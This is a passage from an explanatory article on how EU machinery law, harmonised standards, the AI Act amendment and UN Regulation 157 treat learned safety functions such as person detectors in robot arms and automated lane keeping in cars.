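| Self-evolving person detector, sold separately | A notified body |
| The same detector built into an arm | A notified body, but only for the detector |

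The notified body can examine a sample design, approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or check each machine individually. All three methods work poorly for a detector that changes every month, because examining one version does not cover the next. Makers can avoid this problem by keeping machine learning out of the safety function, so the Regulation gives them a commercial reason to put a conventional limiter outside the model.

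The advantage disappears if the maker relies on the model for safety. The Regulation defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to provide a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. If the arm's maker cites the network's trained caution near people to justify a weaker limiter, that caution arguably becomes a safety function.

It is less clear whether a detector that is trained in the factory and never changes afterwards counts as "self-evolving". A broad reading of the term includes any behaviour that came from training, while a narrow one requires the behaviour to keep changing in use. The difference hardly matters at present for a detector sold separately. Even if it is not self-evolving, it is still a device for detecting people, and its maker cannot assess it alone without standards that cover all the requirements. But if the maker of a robot arm builds the same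 detector into its own product, the narrow reading may remove the need for a notified body altogether, even though failing to detect a person would be just as dangerous.

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups asked to delay the new requirements, fearing that different parties would interpret them differently.

The European Commission can move the two machine-learning categories from the compulsory list to the less strict one. The grounds for keeping a category on the compulsory list include a lack of standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment, so good standards for learned detectors could end the automatic requirement to use an outside body.

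### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Authorities can still act despite this "presumption of conformity" if the machine proves dangerous.

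For example, the law requires the warehouse arm to avoid hazardous situations. A standard can turn this requirement into a formula for the protective distance and a performance level for the limiter. The arm's maker may use another method but must then justify it. The presumption of conformity does not cover hazards outside the standard.

The EU recognised the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 in September 2026, but the standard's status under the new Regulation is less certain. In April 2026 the first decision to cite standards under the Regulation was still "upcoming", according to *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from a meeting on the machinery rules. The old directive still applied in September, and the decision recognising ISO 10218 may name only that directive. If so, the presumption of conformity probably does not carry over to the Regulation, since otherwise the Commission would not need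 separate decisions under it. Makers should check which law the decision names before relying on the standard after 20 January.

In any case, a citation would not settle the questions about learning. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet dealt with AI. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) shows that the Commission requested new machinery standards in January 2025, two years before the Regulation applies.

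Makers must still meet the requirements in the meantime. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to also consider the state of science and technology. The Commission can issue common specifications, which work like a substitute standard. A compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) describes them as an exceptional and voluntary fallback.

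CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned that standards for the related cybersecurity rules, including the five-year log, would not arrive until late 2026, leaving makers only weeks to apply them. The complaint is reasonable, although a company can start keeping a list of software versions without a standard.

### The overlap with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, whatever product they are in. Learned safety components in machinery could have been subject to separate obligations under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

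In July 2026 the European Union changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Regulation has its own AI standards, makers can gain the presumption by following the AI Act's standards, once those exist.

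The amendment does not suspend section 1.2.1, so from January 2027 a self-evolving robot must stay within its task and movement space, even though the additional AI requirements may come about 18 months later. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

The amendment may change little for the warehouse arm if the network has no safety function. The maker of a learned person detector is more likely to benefit, because it should need one conformity assessment instead of two.

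### From 60 to 130 km/h

Cars fall under different rules, some of which set numerical limits. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver stays ready to take over. From January 2021, the regulation allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, effective January 2023.

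A car has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h. The amendment therefore did not raise the speed limit for every approved system. A manufacturer must declare a maximum speed and show that the sensors detect far enough ahead for it. The last column below is calculated with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s².

| Declared maximum speed | Minimum forward detection range | Calculated stopping distance |
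|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 36 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 75 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 109 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 148 m |

At the higher speeds, the required range is almost exactly the stopping distance. That leaves little margin on a wet road, where the car needs more distance to stop, so the system also has to adapt its speed to the conditions.

Range alone is not enough for approval. The manufacturer must give the approval authority an analysis of the hazards and explain how the design controls them. The authority audits this safety case, and the car has to pass tests such as stopping for a stationary vehicle and responding to one that cuts in. The rule for cutting in also contains numbers. In the first version, the car had to avoid a collision if the time left before impact was more than

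time to collision = speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

If the other car is 10 m/s slower, this gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m.

This evidence concerns one car model. The decision to raise the general maximum can hardly have been based on a long safety record, because the vote came only 17 months after the first version took effect, and very few such cars were on the road. It relied mainly on engineering requirements that become stricter with speed. These are a defensible basis for a cap, but they do not show how often a system will fail to recognise an object within its nominal range.

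### Fixed numbers or goals

A fixed numerical limit is easy to check because an inspector can measure whether an arm exceeds 1.0 m/s without seeing its software. A small company also knows what it has to build. If makers must instead justify their own limits, companies under commercial pressure have a reason to choose generous assumptions. Alauda even claimed a safety function that its drone did not have.

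A single limit rarely suits every machine. China's recommended limit of 0.5 m/s near people would not stop a humanoid from kicking or falling, and a limit low enough for a heavy arm near a face would make a light arm needlessly slow. Limits also take time to change. The 60 km/h limit on automated driving lasted two years, even though it largely confined automated driving to traffic jams.

Legal goals adapt better to new designs than fixed limits do. The Machinery Regulation generally requires an emergency stop, which must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements. A humanoid could therefore sit down before its power goes off. The regulation also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. This is harder for a two-legged robot, which could fall. Its maker would have to make the fall harmless or argue that the state of the art allows nothing better.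 A fixed speed limit would not require the maker to address this risk.

The weakness of setting goals in law is that somebody has to judge whether a maker's justification is adequate. The maker of a robot arm with a conventional limiter usually makes this judgement itself before sale, and an authority may not examine the documents until after an accident. A notified body checks earlier, but without an agreed test for learned detectors, two bodies could reach different conclusions about the same detector.

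European machinery law puts goals in the Regulation and numbers in voluntary standards. This works reasonably well for speed and distance, which engineers have measured for decades. For learned safety functions, the goals will take effect before the numbers exist. Until then, a maker can most easily justify a limiter whose safety case still holds when the learned controller issues the most dangerous command the motors can carry out.
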